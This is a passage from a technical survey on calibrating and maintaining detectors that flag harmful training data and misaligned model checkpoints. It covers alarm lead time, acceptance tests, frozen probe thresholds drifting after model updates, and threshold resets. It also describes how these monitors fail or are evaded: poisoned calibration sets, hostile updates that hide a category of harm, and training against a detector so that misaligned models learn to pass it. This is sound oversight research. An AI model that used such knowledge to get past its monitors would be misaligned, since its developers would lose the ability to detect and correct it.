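Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the point where behaviour becomes dangerous. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, 24 runs crossed the 6% line. The alarm sounded before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead time was therefore zero, and the alarm ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late.

Small leads and delays mean little here because checkpoints were ten steps apart and each had at most 72 answers. If all 72 count, the 6% line lies between four and five misaligned answers, so one more or one fewer could shift the measured crossing by a checkpoint.

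An alarm with no lead time still saves work, because testing behaviour at every checkpoint means generating answers and having another model grade them, while the monitor only reads activations. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using the alarm to decide when to run the full test. At a precision of 33%, the developer would run three full tests for each dangerous checkpoint found, which is much less disruptive than halting three runs.

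The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint after the alarm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps while fine-tuning models on insecure code for 40 steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. The last safe checkpoint was typically between steps 8 and 24. If other tasks follow this pattern, a developer who saves checkpoints often enough can keep most of what the model has learned, even if the alarm sounds ten steps after the crossing.

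## Checking the threshold and keeping it valid as the model changes

A threshold that works on the data used to set it can still fail in use, so a developer should test the detector before relying on it. The developer should also repeat the tests during training, because the scores depend on the model's weights, which keep changing.

### Acceptance tests

The first test measures the false-positive rate on clean updates that were not used to build the reference direction or set the threshold. If the target is 1% and the detector flags 58 of 5,000 such updates, the measured rate is 1.16%. The 95% interval is about 0.9% to 1.5%, which is compatible with the target.

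The interval is too narrow if the updates resemble one another. One version of the activation-based monitor in section 8 flagged 29 of 251 safe checkpoints, or 11.6%. Treating the checkpoints as independent gives an interval of about 8% to 16%. Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole training runs instead, because the monitor's errors tend to cluster within runs, and got 3.2% to 21.7%. For training data, the equivalent is to resample whole files or templates. This test also doesn't measure detection, since a detector that flags 1% of updates at random would pass it.

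The second test hides known harmful examples in ordinary data and counts how many the detector flags. Some of these examples should show kinds of harm that the reference direction does not represent. Nghiem and colleagues refitted their monitor with some kinds of harm left out of the calibration data. Without three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out reckless advice about extreme sports, it missed 68%. With the same data left out, it missed only 1.9% for the Mistral model, because that model's remaining calibration runs included many dangerous checkpoints. The number of dangerous examples in the calibration data may therefore have mattered more than the kinds of harm they showed.

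A developer can only plant kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, and planted examples may be easier to find than harm that arises naturally. Small samples also limit the test. Even if the detector catches all 50 planted examples of one kind, it could still miss up to 6% of that kind.

Whether the misses matter depends on how much harmful data it takes to change the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The method keeps the training set at 6,000 examples and varies only the harmful share. It then compares each model with one fine-tuned on correct advice alone, because fine-tuning by itself can change behaviour. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 examples are harmful and a filter catches 80% of them. The remaining 60 make up about 1% of the data, and training a model with a 1% harmful share would show whether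 that is tolerable.

In the third test, a person reads a random sample of flagged and unflagged examples without knowing which are which. This helps expose patterns in the false alarms, such as a tendency to flag numbered lists, but it is poor at finding misses. If 300 unflagged examples from a dataset of a million contain nothing harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged data, or about 10,000 examples, could still be harmful. Reading more examples from just below the threshold helps, because misses are usually more common there. Reading cannot find harm that isn't visible in the text (section 4).

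The fourth test removes the flagged data, retrains the model and compares it with models retrained after the same amount of data was removed at random. The random control matters because random removal alone changed attack success by up to 4 points in the section 4 experiment. Attack success for the unfiltered models in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference reliably takes about five runs of each kind.

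A detector that tends to flag long gradients could beat random removal even if its reference direction were useless. In the experiments by Bach and colleagues (section 6), examples with longer gradients did more damage to safety. Keeping the 20% with the shortest gradients preserved safety even better than keeping those of moderate length, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. A second control, which removes random examples matched to the flagged ones in gradient length and answer length, would reveal this problem. Neither control helps if the final safety test cannot trigger the harmful behaviour, as with a hidden backdoor.

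### How scores move during training

Gradients depend on the weights, so an example's score and the reference direction both change as training proceeds. Sometimes the change reverses an example's effect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. Early on, training on "dog" improved the network's predictions for "sparrow", because the network was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, training on "dog" made those predictions worse, because the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining the network with single examples left out. In Pythia, a family of language models, training on opening brackets also went from helping with closing brackets to hurting, and vice versa. The paper measures influence by how the losses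 on two examples vary together under small changes to the weights, which estimates much the same thing as a gradient dot product.

The ranking of training examples can be very stable over short stretches of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scored examples relative to a Pythia model's final weights, at step 143,000. Using the weights from step 140,000 instead gave a rank correlation of 0.997 with the original scores, and 97% of the examples in the top 5% stayed there. Much earlier checkpoints gave markedly different rankings.

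The optimiser also affects the spread of the scores. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) studies scores computed after passing each example's gradient through the optimiser's own rule. Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's combined momentum and gradient, can give all examples nearly the same score, because the momentum usually determines the sign. A threshold set under AdamW, a common version of Adam, would separate examples quite differently under Lion.

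### What happened to 18 frozen thresholds

The best measurements of a threshold going stale come from activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold as they were. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on a second dataset, which makes 18 cases. Here are five:

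| Update | AUC before | AUC after | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate before | True-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 0.917 | 0.911 | 17.4 | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 0.920 | 0.921 | 6.8 | 41% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | 0.909 | 0.913 | 1.6 | 37% | 43% |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of post-training | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.06 | 83% | 84% |
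| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates.) Across the 18 cases, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. No AUC moved by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed these changes.

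Nine of the ten large rises occurred in the ten cases that started from a base model. Later updates may be less disruptive, but Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the comparison can't establish this. Reading the activations at one token instead of averaging them over the prompt also changed which later updates caused problems.

### Why the ranking survives and the threshold does not

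If the benign and harmful scores form two normal curves and an update moves both to the right by the same distance, the difference between any harmful score and any benign score stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. But more of both curves now lies above the unchanged threshold. The next table shows this for an AUC of 0.917 (d′ = 1.96).

| Shift of both curves, in standard deviations | AUC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
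|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.917 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.917 | 1% | 36% |
| +0.5 | 0.917 | 3.4% | 55% |
| +1.3 | 0.917 | 15% | 82% |

The last row is close to what happened to the Mistral base model, where the true-positive rate rose from 40% to 79%. A downward shift is more dangerous because the detector misses more harmful updates while raising fewer false alarms, which may look like an improvement.

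A change in the spread of the benign scores also affects the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim estimated each change in the rate from the new mean and standard deviation of these scores. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 preplanned tests, compared with 73% when they used only the change in mean. In the 22 tests where the rate had moved substantially, this fell to 77% using both measures and 41% using the mean alone.

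This argument doesn't depend on activations, so it should apply to gradient scores too. Dot products may be especially vulnerable because gradients tend to shrink as a model learns its data. Suppose benign scores centre on zero, and both the example's gradient and the reference gradient become 20% shorter. All scores shrink by 36%, so a fixed threshold that was 2.3 standard deviations above the benign mean is now 3.6 above it. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.014%, and for a detector with a d′ of 1.56, the true-positive rate falls from 22% to 2%. Cosine scores avoid this problem but can still shift if the model's gradients become more or less aligned with the reference. These figures are calculated, and none of the gradient detectors in the earlier sections has a measured false-positive rate for a threshold kept through further training.

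### Resetting the threshold on stored examples

The simplest fix is to score the old calibration set with the new weights and choose the threshold again. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts in nine of the base-model cases, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset does not restore the old true-positive rate, because the new rate depends on how well the updated model separates the two groups. For the Mistral base model, the true-positive rate was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

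The stored set has to stay free of harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Replacing five lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases. This attack was predicted in section 5 from the ranks of the scores. Accidental contamination would usually do less damage because it would not consist of the highest-scoring harmful prompts.

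Live traffic is a poor substitute for a stored set. Shire and Kim also tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, the true-positive rate fell to between 21% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts raised the threshold.

They also compared ways to detect when a reset is needed. They tested many layers of each model and counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

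| Check after an update | Damaged thresholds caught | Undamaged thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls by 0.05 or drops below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Statistical test for any change in benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False-positive rate estimated from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The second check raises too many alarms because most updates change the scores a little. The last two checks measure the quantity that matters and need no new labels.

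### A recheck routine

A developer needs to store the examples themselves, since their old scores are useless once the weights change. The store should contain:

- a calibration set and a separate clean test set, both sorted by format and topic (section 5 covers their size);
- labelled harmful examples of each kind that the detector should catch;
- the texts that produced the reference direction;
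- the threshold, the checkpoint, and the settings for layers, projection, batch size and optimiser.

Only a few people should be able to change any of it.

Sorting the clean examples into groups matters because the false-positive rate can rise sharply in one group while the average barely changes. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.17, but its rate on safe prompts that sound dangerous rose by a factor of 2.2.

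The labelled harmful examples guard against hostile updates that hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. Shire and Kim simulated this attack on three categories. For one category, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 points without triggering either the AUC check or the check on benign scores. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three of these attempts. However, they designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker has tried to evade it.

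Checks should be most frequent at the start of training. Huang and colleagues recalculated the threshold of their activation-based gate every 20 steps while fine-tuning models on harmless instructions. In all six settings, the threshold moved noticeably at first and then settled. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on three datasets and found larger errors after 25 steps than after 100 or 400. At 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 10 after training on a safety dataset and 1.6 after training on general instructions. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but they suggest that safety training needs particular care.

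Frequent checks can use a small sample, such as 200 clean examples. The false-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2% if the mean clean score shifts toward the threshold by 0.27 standard deviations, and 200 scores give the mean with a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations. At the speed that Kim and colleagues reported, computing 200 gradients takes about five minutes. If the mean or spread has changed, the developer can score the full set. Checking the false-positive rate by counting flags takes more data. With 1,000 clean examples and a 1% target, an alarm set at 16 or more flags would go off about 5% of the time when the rate is still 1%, and 84% of the time when it has doubled.

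The reference direction needs its own recalculation schedule. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the gradient of a safety score to correct a model during fine-tuning. To measure how long that direction lasts, they take the cosine between it and the direction recalculated k steps later. A value near 1 means the direction has held, and a negative value means it has reversed. They then use the longest recalculation interval that keeps the cosine above a chosen limit. In their runs, the direction held for several steps and then gradually drifted. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also refreshes its reference gradients after a fixed number of steps. Hu and colleagues define an example's harm as an average over all the weights that fine-tuning passes through, but they calculate it only at the starting weights to save time. This worked in their short runs but is riskier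 in long ones.

The comparison should use the same reference texts both times. In the model of shared gradients from section 5, with an average cosine of 0.05 between examples, two references built from separate sets of ten texts would have a cosine of only about 0.34 even if the weights had not changed.

These rules cover the main cases:

| What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The false-positive rate has doubled or halved, overall or in an important group | Reset the threshold |
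| Detection of stored harmful examples is still down after a reset, or the reference cosine is below its limit | Rebuild the reference direction, then recalibrate |
| The optimiser, layers, batch size or training method has changed | Recalibrate before screening anything |
| The model may already be compromised | Go back to trusted weights |

The limits are judgement calls. Shire and Kim chose a factor of two after seeing their first results, and a developer with few reviewers may want a tighter limit.

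Nghiem and colleagues provide some direct support for the third row. They calibrated their monitor on models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. When they applied it to models with all weights in training, it still ranked checkpoints fairly well (AUC 0.92 to 0.93), but at the old threshold it missed about 21.5% of dangerous ones, up from 1.8%. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until they refitted it on that model's own data, which cut the misses to 16.4%.

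In the last row's case, a monitor calibrated on safe starting models failed on models that were already misaligned, and recalibrating it did not restore a reliable balance of errors. GradShield's scores also failed when they came from a compromised model (section 6).

### Choosing training runs by the detector's verdict

A detector becomes less trustworthy when developers use its results to choose which models to keep. Matt MacDermott gives a worked example in the post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). "Aligned" here means having the goals the developers intended, not the geometric sense used for scores. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails could pass after a tiny change to its weights.

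If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, training will probably make that tiny change. The final model passes whether or not it is aligned, so its chance of being aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the penalty, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

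MacDermott concludes that using such a detector to reject finished models is a good idea, but that training against it is bound to fail. Rejection still selects for misaligned models that the detector misses. One in ten misaligned models could evade the detector before the test, whereas all the misaligned models that pass can evade it.

The 50% also depends on generous assumptions. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott also suggests combining several independent detectors. Two independent tests as good as the one in the example would raise the 50% to 90%, but would take about 11 training runs for each model that passes both. Two gradient detectors with similar reference texts, however, would probably miss the same harmful updates.

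One commenter objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and none of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned falls from 50% to 35%, because in the hard case the process continues until a misaligned model passes. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%. MacDermott replies that testing is still useful whenever some ideas work and others don't.

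A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, develops this point by arguing that each failure is evidence that the developer's ideas are worse than they seemed. It also disputes the claim that training against a detector is always a mistake. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones, and training can change both. If training against the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, a passing model would still have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than 50%. The reply adds that few organisations can afford to discard many expensive runs, and it recommends using good detectors on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work. Whether training against a particular detector improves the model or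 only hides the problem is an empirical question, and neither post offers experiments.

Gradient detectors face both kinds of pressure. SafeGrad trains against its own score by projecting out any conflict with its reference (section 4), so a score of zero from that reference is no evidence that the update is safe. Filtering creates a milder version of the problem, because every harmful example left in the data scored below the threshold. A second scan with the same detector and weights will flag nothing, however many harmful examples remain.

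Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad model passes by chance. If a safety test wrongly passes a harmful model 5% of the time, a developer who tries ten filter settings on a dataset that no setting can fix has a 40% chance of at least one false pass. Similarly, picking the detector with the best score tends to overstate its quality. If 20 reference directions are equally good and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.04 too high. A developer can limit both problems by recording every discarded run and setting, and by keeping one set of harmful examples and one detector of a different kind out of all decisions until the final model is ready.
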